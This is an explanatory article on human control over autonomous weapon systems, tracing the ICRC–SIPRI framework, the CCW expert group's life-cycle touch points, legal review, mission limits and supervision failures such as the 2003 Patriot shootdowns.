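# Human control across the weapon life cycle: the ICRC–SIPRI framework and its use in the CCW talks

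## What has to be controlled, and when

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, and much of the discussion has been about how much control people must keep, over what, and at which point in the weapon's life. In June 2020 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and assists war's victims, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies arms and conflict, published a joint report on that question. Their report sorts practical measures of control by type and by stage (design, deployment and use).

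The definition of an AWS depends only on a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting a target and applying force to it. It therefore covers some old and simple devices, and an AWS need not use artificial intelligence. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists examples including mines, some loitering munitions (which circle over an area in search of a target) and the close-in systems that shoot down incoming missiles. The definition excludes a weapon that only steers itself or locks on to a target that a person has already picked. It also excludes software that helps people decide.

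After activation, the weapon's sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radar signature. The weapon applies force when the readings match a target profile, a stored set of features that represents, for example, a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it has at most chosen the profile, the area and the time span. Unlike a gunner aiming at a particular tank, a commander who activates an AWS over a valley does not know at that moment exactly what it will strike, or when or where. Anything that matches the tank profile in the next hour will trigger a strike, even a tank whose crew has just surrendered.

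International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, puts its duties on people. Anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack is a user of the weapon and must apply three rules. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm users expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions in attack require users to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate.

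*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), the joint ICRC–SIPRI report, describes three difficulties in applying these rules. The first, which it calls the "numbers" challenge, is that sensors supply measurements, but judging whether harm is excessive requires weighing things that have no common unit. The second is context. A house is a military objective while enemy troops use it and stops being one when they leave, and its status may change after the weapon is activated. The third is predictability, since users can limit a weapon's effects only if they can reasonably foresee them. Even a weapon that follows fixed rules poses this problem, because the outcome depends on who and what is nearby when it fires.

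How hard this is depends partly on when an attack legally begins. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers everything in its area that fits the target profile. Another interpretation is that it begins later, when the weapon detects or selects a target, which would mean that an attack could begin when nobody is deciding anything. If an attack begins at activation, the user has to make a broad judgement early. In its 2026 paper, the ICRC says commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, across its whole area and for as long as it is active. They can do this only where strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

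### From the moment of attack to the whole life cycle

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its member states began with informal meetings on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and in 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, counted 84 countries at the Group's second meeting, in April 2018. The Group adopts its reports by consensus, so any state can block a text. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, five states at the 2018 talks opposed work on a new treaty, a political declaration or any other new measure: Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The Group's agreed wording is therefore cautious,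 and a phrase that stayed in it is good evidence of what states could accept.

The ICRC raised the matter of timing before the GGE first met. Its *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), a paper for the CCW meeting of April 2016, divides the life cycle into three stages: people develop and program the weapon, a commander or operator deploys and activates it, and the weapon then operates, selecting and attacking targets by itself. Nobody disputed that people exercise control in the first two stages. But in its statement to the same meeting, *Autonomous weapons* (2016), the ICRC said it was still unclear whether this early control "is sufficient to overcome minimal or no human control" during operation.

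The ICRC thought the control needed depended on the weapon and how it was used. A fixed missile-defence system with a single task, operating briefly in uncluttered surroundings, might be predictable enough for its operator to answer for the results, but a mobile weapon with several tasks, roaming a wide and crowded area for a long time, might not be. The ICRC also pointed out that programmers may know nothing about the specific situations in which someone will later deploy their product, which is a reason to doubt early control even when the programming is excellent.

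In November 2017 the GGE called for further work on human–machine interaction in the development, deployment and use of these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of researchers with funding from the German foreign ministry, took up the subject in *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS* (2018), which its members presented in Geneva on 9 April 2018, the day the GGE's spring session opened.

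The terms "control by design" and "control in use", which people now often apply to the whole debate, come from this panel. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) reports that panel member Marcel Dickow used the first for technical features of the machine that make human control possible, such as its interface, and the second for procedures that do so. For either to work, Dickow said, a human must be able to understand the situation, including the state of the weapon and its surroundings, and must have the option to intervene and take back control.

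Dickow ranked arrangements by how much of this they require. At the top, a person frequently updates their understanding and has to act before any attack starts. At the bottom, nobody has an immediate picture of the situation or an immediate way to step in. Anja Dahlmann, also of iPRAW, called this "boxed autonomy", in which people gather the information and set the safeguards beforehand, and the machine follows predefined failure modes if it detects a fault. Two years earlier, the ICRC had worried about this case, where all the human control comes before operation. In a statement to the GGE, iPRAW cautioned that limits on time and space may let a commander contain the harmful effects within the box, but do not make the system itself more predictable.

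In the same statement, iPRAW compared two hypothetical weapons that both select and engage targets without human intervention. One only intercepts incoming munitions, while the other also fires back at the source. For the interceptor, iPRAW thought that the system's design and continued supervision after activation could together provide meaningful human control. Firing back is different because someone would first have to understand the situation at the source and make a legal judgement about it. A shell in flight is the same kind of target wherever it is, but the gun that fired it may stand in an empty field or beside a block of flats. A technical definition cannot separate the two weapons because their critical functions are alike. They differ in how much the user needs to know about a particular place at a particular time.

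Other participants picked up the distinction, including Peter Asaro, who spoke for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars. In March 2019 he welcomed the distinction and credited it to iPRAW. He added that ultimate responsibility for the use of force lies in the specific context of use, which ranks control during use above the other half of the distinction.

### The phases in the GGE's documents

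The GGE separately developed a longer list. In April 2018 its chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, showed delegates a semicircular chart of four phases in which people could exercise control, which became known as the "sunrise" slide. Delegations then proposed more phases. *Human Machine Touchpoints*, a working paper the United Kingdom submitted for the August session, discussed human control over weapon development and targeting cycles. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reported that the paper added national policies to the chart, extending control back to decisions a government makes before development begins.

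According to UNA-UK, the British government held that existing international law is already sufficient to govern weapons from design to disposal, though it was willing to discuss how to deliver and assure human control. A long list of control points can suit a state that wants no treaty, because some national procedure already exists for most of the points.

The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the six "touch points" that delegations settled on, numbered 0 to 5. Two years later, Boulanin and colleagues adopted these and described what happens at each. They refer to "five key phases" but also list six.

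| No. | Touch point, in the words of the United Nations report | What Boulanin and colleagues place there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "political direction in the pre-development phase" | Study: officials identify the technical requirements |
| 1 | "research and development" | Developers settle the weapon's technical characteristics |
| 2 | "testing, evaluation and certification" | Acquisition: tests, and a final legal review of whether forces can use the weapon lawfully |
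| 3 | "deployment, training, command and control" | User training and operating procedures, through to mission planning |
| 4 | "use and abort" | From activation until the attack ends or someone stops it |
| 5 | "post-use assessment" | Study of the effects, for future lessons |

Alongside the list, the Group affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, and that states should consider this "across the entire life cycle of the weapons system". Some delegations argued that no single touch point could describe the human role, and that dividing control among several does not dilute responsibility, because accountability applies across all of them. The chair's summary also records the view that humans need to take the concrete decisions on when and where to use force. These positions are compatible only if control at the later touch points still matters in its own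 right.

One of four real weapons that delegations examined that year was an anti-tank artillery round that releases two munitions, each of which scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors. A munition fires a metal slug if it finds a target and destroys itself if it doesn't. The human chooses the target area and can do nothing after the release. By the United Nations account, the system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states, and its presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than an ordinary explosive warhead. So at least two governments had accepted a weapon that humans control only before the release. But they had accepted it for a narrow class of target, a small area and what must be a very short search, so the example lends little support to accepting a weapon that searches a town for a day.

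The GGE's 2018 report listed ten possible guiding principles, none of them specifically about human–machine interaction. In 2019 the Group affirmed eleven, including one that, as quoted by Boulanin and colleagues, says this interaction "should ensure that the potential use" of these weapons complies with international law, particularly IHL. The principle does not specify how much interaction is needed, and in its conclusions that year the Group asked for further clarification of "the type and degree of human–machine interaction required".

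### The 2020 report

Vincent Boulanin and Moa Peldán Carlsson of SIPRI tried to provide that clarification with Neil Davison and Netta Goussac, who had both followed the CCW talks for the ICRC. The two organisations held a workshop in Stockholm on 17 and 18 June 2019, with funding from the Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries. The authors thank 29 participants, including Asaro and Dahlmann. The participants worked through realistic hypothetical cases on land, at sea and in the air, varying the likely presence of civilians, the target profile, the sensors and the weapon's reliance on machine learning. No single combination of controls suited every case. The experts disagreed on whether better technology could one day do what the law now requires of people, but both sides accepted a common minimum of three kinds of measure. The conclusions are the authors' own and do not bind the participants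 or the two organisations.

The report's central test has two parts. First, the user must be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects in the specific environment of use, which requires understanding both the weapon and that environment. Second, the user must exercise judgement and intent in the use of force in specific attacks, which requires effective influence over how the weapon functions in those attacks. The second part has an ethical basis as well as a legal one. The ICRC had already told the GGE in its *Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2019) that ethical considerations also demand human control.

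A person can meet one of the two requirements without meeting the other. A commander might predict a weapon's behaviour very well without forming any intention about the attack it carries out, and an operator might approve every strike on a screen with little idea of what lies around the target. When the operator merely rubber-stamps the machine's calculation in this way, Boulanin and colleagues regard the system as potentially an AWS "masquerading" as a remote-controlled weapon.

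The framework's three kinds of measure serve both parts of the test. Controls on weapon parameters limit the targets, area, duration and effects, and include fail-safe rules. Controls on the environment shape the place of use, for example by keeping civilians out of it. Controls on human–machine interaction let people supervise the weapon in operation, intervene and deactivate it. The framework also sorts these measures by the stage at which people carry them out, and its verbs mostly mark the stage: designers "enable" and "ensure", those who deploy the weapon "set", and users "maintain" and "enforce". The entries below are arranged by those verbs, with a dash where the framework gives no separate entry.

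| Type of measure | In design | In deployment | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon parameters | Limit target type and profile; enable control over area and duration; ensure fail-safe rules and mechanisms | Set constraints on area and duration, on the target and on the application of force | – |
| Environment | – | – | Maintain an understanding of the surroundings; exclude protected persons and objects; enforce exclusion zones, barriers and warnings |
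| Human–machine interaction | Ensure a mechanism for supervision, intervention and deactivation; train users | Set the parameters for supervision, intervention and deactivation | Maintain supervision; keep the ability to intervene (by a veto, for instance) and to deactivate |

The columns don't separate the measures as neatly as they appear to. A barrier keeps people out only if someone puts it up before activation, so work on the environment begins in deployment at the latest. User training appears next to the design mechanisms, although the ICRC–SIPRI list of phases starts it in deployment.

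The sources also divide the life cycle at different points and label the stages differently. "Control by design" and "control in use" are iPRAW's terms. Boulanin and colleagues cite the panel's later report, *Focus on Human Control* (2019), but write "in design", "in deployment" and "in use" instead. The distinction between the two sets of terms later blurred. For example, the ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina uses "control in use" in passing in *Operationalising human control*, a Grounded Curiosity article on the 2020 findings.

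The difference affects how mission planning is classified. Boulanin and colleagues assign it to deployment and start the use phase at activation. A passage in the chair's summary of the 2018 talks, close to iPRAW's wording, extends control over use to "planning, tasking and operation". A planner who draws the boundary of a weapon's search area is therefore exercising control in use under the summary's wording, but control in deployment under Boulanin and colleagues' scheme.

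Boulanin and colleagues also object that delegations had come to treat the phases as a sequence of equally important steps. In their view, the analysis has to start from the use of the weapon in a specific attack, because that is where the critical functions run without a human and where one can find out which controls the law and ethics require. Designers, testers and legal reviewers then work backwards from those requirements. The paper responds firmly to the doubt the ICRC had voiced in 2016, stating that human involvement at earlier stages "cannot be a substitute for control measures implemented at the point of use".

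## Before activation: design, testing and legal review

The people who work on a weapon before anyone activates it can decide how well a future commander will be able to understand, restrict and stop it, though they cannot judge an attack that may be years away. Boulanin and colleagues consider these decisions in the study, research and acquisition phases.

### Requirements and national policy

In the study phase, officials write technical requirements that specify what the weapon should attack, in what surroundings, and whether a person must be able to supervise it. If they leave out supervision, the engineers have no reason to provide the radio link and control station that supervision depends on, and adding these to a finished weapon may be impractical. The evidence of good work at this stage is mostly in documents, such as a requirement that names the intended place of use and the controls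 needed there, and a national policy to check it against. Boulanin and colleagues also suggest including human control in the system-safety handbooks that some countries, including Sweden, issue to the people who buy and modify military equipment.

One example of a national policy is Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued in November 2012. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), assigns responsibilities for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons. It also sets guidelines meant to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", which is force that harms people or damages objects the operators did not mean to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent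 allow. According to FAS's *Weapons Autonomy*, the causes of failure listed in the 2012 text include jamming, spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor), decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank analysis that predates the 2023 revision. An organisation that wants to develop an AWS must pass a demanding review by senior officials unless the weapon is exempt, as cyber weapons are. This review is in addition to the testing and oversight that every US weapon goes through, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working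 group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on development.

A policy like this can fail because of how it defines an AWS. If officials classify a project as something else, it may never face the extra review. In Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Noah Tan warned that people routinely conflate terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and wanted the existing definitions tightened. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, proposing to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

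The directive's status in 2026 is unsettled. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, dated the latest update to January 2023. On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to issue a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending when Tan wrote in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Congress has also enacted a provision that brings legal reviews into the rules on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the directive had no testing protocols specific to AI, which is a gap for the new version to fill.

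### What the engineers fix

Boulanin and colleagues want legal reviewers involved during research and development, when engineers design and build the weapon to meet its requirements, so that the reviewers can help translate legal requirements into engineering decisions. A lawyer who first sees the weapon when it is finished can reject it or restrict its use, but can't easily have it changed.

The target profile may use heat, weight, density, speed, electromagnetic signature or image recognition. To decide how narrow to make it, engineers need a record of what else triggers the weapon, including civilian objects likely to be in its area. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC legal paper dated October 2025, compares two profiles. One, based on the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of an enemy submarine type, is unlikely to match a merchant ship.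 The other, for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, carries a high risk of matching similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

More precise sensors would not fully solve the problem of identifying which trucks are military objectives. Unlike a submarine, which is a military objective by its nature, a truck becomes one only through its use, and its shape is the same whether it carries soldiers or a family. Engineers can add a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals, but the list is only as reliable as the latest survey of the area.

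Boulanin and colleagues regard adjustable limits as the most basic design requirement. Because designers don't know where each attack will take place, they have to let the user set the area and duration of operation. They also build in fail-safe rules, which make the weapon stop, destroy itself or return to a set place if it malfunctions or leaves its boundaries. A 1907 treaty already required naval mines to become harmless once their user lost control of them. The ICRC holds that a weapon nobody can stop in time needs an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. Trials can show whether these mechanisms work, including under jamming. But a boundary rule responds only to the weapon's own position, so it won't stop the weapon if a bus enters the permitted area.

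The interface determines what an operator can see and how quickly a command takes effect. A video link shows a target and its surroundings, while a radar screen may show only a moving symbol. Designers also decide whether the operator picks from the machine's list of possible targets, approves each strike, or has to veto a strike to stop it. The veto arrangement is especially sensitive to latency, the delay between a person's decision and its execution, which can range from milliseconds to minutes. If the latency is longer than the time between detection and firing, the veto comes too late to prevent the strike.

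Boulanin and colleagues collect advice on interfaces from research on human–robot interaction. The display should suit the operator's working environment and experience, and let the operator concentrate on the main task instead of steering the machine. It could also show how accurate its information is likely to be, for example by colour. Otherwise, a doubtful match and a near-certain one may appear as identical symbols. A working paper before the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019) calls supervision, intervention and deactivation "absolute minimum requirements" and says designers must make timely intervention possible, but adds that "even that is no panacea".

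### Testing, user trials and legal review

In the acquisition phase, the armed forces decide whether to accept the weapon and for which uses. Certification requires tests of the complete system and its components to establish how reliable and predictable they are. The people who will operate the weapon then try it in user trials. These trials may show that a veto that worked in technical tests is useless because operators cannot tell what the weapon is about to do. Boulanin and colleagues want such findings to change the planned controls before deployment.

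Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. This legal review considers the weapon's normal or expected uses, so its reliability depends on the assumptions and test results behind it. Approval of a weapon for use against warships in open water is weak evidence that using it in a harbour would be lawful.

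Machine learning makes this problem worse. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay based on three articles in the journal *International Law Studies*, warns that unrepresentative training data can cause a system to misidentify targets systematically. For example, engineers might train and test an image-recognition system on tanks in open desert, and a commander might then use it in a snow-covered town. Even excellent test scores would not show how often the system mistakes a snowplough for a tank. Testers can add snow and towns, but the essay's author doubts that they can foresee every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts.

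A weapon that keeps learning after its legal review is even harder to approve, because its behaviour may have changed since the lawyers examined it. The ICRC says a state must conduct a new review if learning changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. It also discusses swarms whose collective behaviour testers can describe only as a probability distribution, and doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects. In its view, using a weapon that nobody can understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing", and such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful.

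This leaves open how much understanding is enough. Boulanin and colleagues expect users to understand a system well enough to predict its operation and effects in the circumstances, but not to know its inner workings in depth. The Just Security essay similarly argues that nobody expects commanders to know the physics of a bullet, and that specialists can supply the technical detail. But specialists can only pass on what the tests have shown, so the commander has to know what the tests didn't cover.

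Legal review is also limited because states disagree about which restrictions on AWS already follow from IHL. Even with better testing, two honest reviewers in different countries could reach different conclusions about the same weapon. Partly for this reason, the ICRC considers national reviews essential but no substitute for internationally agreed limits.

### Whether early control can be enough

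Some argue that if design, testing and legal review go well, human control is already built into the weapon. In July 2018 a contributor to the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog, whose posts do not represent the organisation's position, argued that "autonomous control is human control" because people write the software that determines whether and when the weapon attacks. On this view, the choice is between two human decisions, one that a person makes during the attack and one that people made earlier and encoded for a machine to carry out. Control can therefore exist, according to this argument, even if nobody can watch or intervene.

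In the post, the contributor defined meaningful control as whatever human or technical measures ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and the law, and did not conclude that every programmed weapon is acceptable. Such control will sometimes require a great deal of direct human involvement and sometimes none after activation. A reader asked how programmers could control a system that keeps learning. The contributor replied that developers would have to confine it to acceptable behaviour in advance, but left open whether lawyers should review each new behaviour or the learning process. The ICRC's later paper comes close to the first option, since it requires a new review when learning alters the critical functions.

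In a 2019 paper to the GGE on its "system of control", Australia made the less radical argument that a military controls a weapon through measures that accumulate over all the stages of its life, so control does not have to depend on any single moment. The Australian Mission in Geneva's statement from the previous year, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, had asked for more attention to how modern militaries exercise control, called a ban premature, and said uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) treats the proposal as an attempt to connect broad principles with technical standards. It says the link between them usually lacks a structure in which the principles apply and a legal standard that performance measurements could test. The Australian approach has the strength of giving officials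 something to check at each stage, but a complete set of checks does not by itself establish that anyone has judged the particular attack.

Boulanin and colleagues answer both arguments with the three problems of numbers, context and predictability. Surrender illustrates the problem of numbers. According to the ICRC, some states, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk. Engineers therefore have no agreed signal to encode, and a soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Context is a problem because the facts can change between programming and activation, as well as during the attack. For these reasons, Boulanin and colleagues reject early involvement as a substitute for control at the point of use.

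Some experts at the 2019 workshop expected better machines to overcome these problems. They saw technology as the only limit on autonomy, so a more sophisticated weapon could take on more tasks and its user would need less control during an attack. This argument is stronger now than in 2020, when Boulanin and colleagues described machine perception as strong only in narrow tasks. It is most persuasive about context, because a commander's knowledge may be an hour old when the weapon fires, while a good sensor measures the scene at that moment.

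It is weaker on the other two problems. The most capable recognition software relies on machine learning, which is typically more opaque than software with written rules, so progress on context may reduce predictability. The numbers problem is partly legal. If the law requires a person to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, a machine that always reached the same answer as a person would still not satisfy it. The technology-oriented camp reads the law differently, and test results cannot settle that disagreement.

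Both camps still expect users to apply at least the framework's three kinds of measures in an attack. One camp sees these measures as compensating for technical shortcomings that may disappear, while the other sees them as permanent. This disagreement hardly affects a commander using today's weapons, but it matters a lot for rules meant to last for decades.

In its 2025 paper, the ICRC argues that technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism, or instructions issued before an attack, do not on their own fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. The duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful continues after the attack begins. The ICRC also rejects the excuse that cancelling was not feasible because the weapon acted too fast. If another suitable weapon would have allowed a person to step in quickly and reduce civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to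 choose that one. A weapon's design can therefore affect whether choosing it is lawful.

The Just Security essay gives early decisions more weight. It describes control as a series of judgements by developers, commanders and operators, and suggests that operators may have the least control. Limits that a commander sets beforehand can matter more than intervening at the last minute. This is a good reason to put more effort into design and planning, but it does not show that design is enough, because commanders set limits for a particular deployment and operators still have to end engagements that go wrong. Boulanin and colleagues add that spreading control over many people may dilute their sense of responsibility.

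Design alone comes closest to providing enough human control when a weapon attacks only incoming missiles or warships. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a user activating such a weapon may reasonably assume that whatever fits its target profile will be a lawful target. They also accept that, in some narrow circumstances, a weapon aimed only at objects needs no human supervision. Even then, someone has to make sure when the weapon is used that no airliner or fishing boat is in danger.

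## Planning, starting and supervising an attack

Before a weapon reaches a military unit, its engineers settle how it responds to what its sensors detect. Mission planners then decide where and for how long it will operate. Boulanin and colleagues describe mission planning as the choice of objectives, target profiles and rules of engagement (a force's own orders about when it may use its weapons).

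### Setting the limits of a mission

Planners can program limits on where and for how long an AWS operates. Users can also impose these limits directly by fixing the weapon in one place, steering it by remote control, or switching it on only briefly. Boulanin and colleagues give no maximum number of hours or square kilometres, because what the law permits depends on the weapon and the place. Planners also need to know how many munitions the weapon carries and what each one does, because this limits the harm one activation can cause.

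Even a weapon that works perfectly needs limits on where and for how long it operates. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) gives the example of a loitering munition that attacks only radars but may hit one with civilians nearby. A smaller area and a shorter flight leave fewer radars for it to find, so the planner has a better chance of checking the surroundings of each one beforehand.

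Such limits work best against targets whose legal status is stable, such as warships. People are the hardest case, because a soldier can surrender or collapse from a wound at any moment. Boulanin and colleagues therefore think a weapon aimed at people is likely to need close human supervision in all circumstances, or even full remote control.

Users can also try to keep civilians out of the area where a weapon operates. At sea and in the air, they can declare an exclusion zone and use radar and radio to keep civilian ships and aircraft away while the weapon is active. On land, they can put up barriers and signs or broadcast warnings. Landmines are a discouraging precedent, because nobody can supervise a mine and the fences and warning signs that armies relied on did not protect civilians well enough. A 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. An air-defence battery's exclusion zone has the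 advantage of being needed only while the battery is switched on. But no barrier can exclude a soldier who surrenders inside it, and users must still judge the attack after closing off an area.

### Activation as the start of the attack

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. When a soldier fires a rifle, the decision and the violence are almost simultaneous, but when a commander activates an AWS, they may be hours apart. Boulanin and colleagues treat the attack as starting at activation because potential targets are "directly endangered" from then on. They take the phrase from a 1982 survey by the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, in which members generally felt that laying a mine amounts to an attack once the mine directly endangers someone.

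On the rival view, an attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. This has some intuitive appeal, because an activated weapon may find no target and return without harming anyone. One objection is that an act can be an attack even if it causes no harm, as when someone fires a shell that fails to explode.

The choice between these views determines what a court or a commander would examine afterwards. If detection starts the attack, one six-hour flight could contain several attacks. If activation starts it, the flight is a single attack, and the duty to cancel or suspend it lasts the full six hours. A drawback of the activation view is that the user's single advance judgement becomes vaguer as the flight gets longer.

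### An invented illustration

Some invented numbers help show the effect of time and supervision. Suppose an AWS circles over a stretch of road, searching for enemy supply trucks. Twenty civilian vehicles enter the area every hour, and the weapon misidentifies 1% of them as supply trucks.

Expected false matches = civilian vehicles entering per hour × hours × false-match rate

For half an hour, the expected number of false matches, m, is 20 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.1. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m), or about 10%. The table compares this with longer missions and counts only false matches that nobody stops.

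| Mission | Expected unstopped false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour, no supervisor | 0.1 | about 10% |
| Six hours, no supervisor | 1.2 | about 70% |
| Six hours, supervisor stops 80% | 0.24 | about 21% |
| Six hours, same supervisor, link down half the time | 0.72 | about 51% |

In the last case, 0.6 false matches are expected while the link is down and nobody can stop them, and another 0.12 are expected to get past the supervisor during the rest of the mission. Cutting the flight to half an hour prevents more mistaken attacks than the supervisor does, and it works without a radio link.

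Engineers determine the 1% rate, but the risk of a false match during an attack also depends on traffic, which is known only at the time of use. If it is market day and 60 vehicles an hour use the road, the half-hour mission has an expected 0.3 false matches and a 26% chance of at least one, even though the weapon has not changed.

The calculation assumes that vehicles arrive independently at a steady average rate, that each has the same chance of a false match, and that link failures are unrelated to traffic. Real errors may cluster, because if one lorry in a relief convoy matches the profile, the identical lorries behind it probably will too. The calculation is also not the legal test, since IHL sets no permitted number of false matches. Even a 10% risk could be unlawful if the attacker had a safer way to achieve the same result.

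### Choosing and supervising

The ICRC says an effective supervisor needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a working way to do so. How much the supervisor decides depends on the arrangement. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish four types of human choice about a target, adapting a classification by Daniele Amoroso and others.

| Type | What the weapon does | What the person does |
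|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applies force to the target it is given | Deliberates about the target before every use of force |
| 2 | Lists possible targets | Chooses which to attack |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve the attack |
| 4 | Selects a target and applies force | Can veto, override or cancel |

Type 1 is a remote-controlled weapon and type 4 is an AWS. Types 2 and 3 count as remote-controlled only if the person deliberates. If the operator approves the machine's proposals without examining them, a weapon sold as type 3 may give that person less influence than a type 4 weapon gives an alert supervisor. Records could help expose this, for example by showing that an operator approved hundreds of targets in a second or two each.

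Scholars disagree about how far down this scale human control may go. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, make types 1 and 2 the default and allow lower levels only as agreed exceptions. They might accept a human veto alone for systems such as Israel's Iron Dome that defend occupied sites or vehicles. They reject any weapon that operates without human involvement after activation, and consider control at the planning stage alone too permissive. Boulanin and colleagues are slightly more lenient, accepting unsupervised weapons against objects in some narrow circumstances.

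The surroundings also affect which measures are feasible. If nobody is interfering, users can supervise lightly while the weapon travels and closely once it is armed and searching. An enemy who jams the link can remove that supervision, perhaps when it is most needed. Planners who expect jamming therefore have to rely more on a narrow target type, tight limits and a fail-safe. They also have to rely more on these measures when a ship faces too many incoming missiles for a person to assess each one in time.

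Stopping a weapon can be dangerous. The ICRC points out that an aircraft cannot halt in mid-air, and that a sudden switch to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot doesn't know what is happening. It suggests safeguards that always alert the operator and leave enough time to act before the weapon fires. Defina, writing in Grounded Curiosity, similarly says that militaries may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. They would then give up some of the speed that makes these weapons attractive.

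### How supervision fails

People are poor at watching a machine that usually works, and they fail in three ways. The first is over-trust, or automation bias, in which operators assume that the system is right and turn their attention elsewhere. This gets worse as the system becomes more reliable. The second is under-trust, in which operators ignore correct information because the system has given false alarms or its display is confusing. Boulanin and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example. The third is loss of situational awareness, in which a previously idle operator cannot work out what is going on in time when an emergency arises.

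During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, as MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reported. The British inquiry into the Tornado found several causes. According to Caplin (2004), a defence minister reporting to Parliament, the battery mistook the jet for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal had failed, the Patriot's programmed criteria for such missiles were too wide, and its rules of engagement were not robust enough.

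The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary also lists firing doctrine, crew training and the battery's "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own. FlightGlobal reported that vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. The crew, trained to react quickly and trust the system, had about a minute to decide. The board of inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

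Boulanin and colleagues attribute both shootdowns to a loss of situational awareness, though over-trust would explain the findings on the Tornado at least as well. They also quote the commander's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", recorded by John Hawley of the US Army Research Laboratory, who wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017) for the Washington think tank CNAS.

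The Patriot case also supports an argument against relying on a last human decision. Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018) summarises a session during the Geneva talks at which Larry Lewis of the US research organisation CNA discussed a Patriot shootdown. The operator had gone ahead with the attack on a misidentified aircraft. Lewis argued that broader human involvement may be better than having a person decide the final engagement. The Tornado inquiry partly supports this, since better classification criteria and training might have prevented the disaster. But control at the time of use also seems to have been too weak, because communications equipment was missing and other units might have recognised the jet.

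Better training and more active work can help. Hawley wants operators to learn when they can trust the machine, and to practise unusual cases continually, because unused skills fade. People also stay more alert when searching for something than when monitoring a screen. For this reason, Boulanin and colleagues suggest it may be better to keep targeting under direct remote control unless human reactions are too slow.

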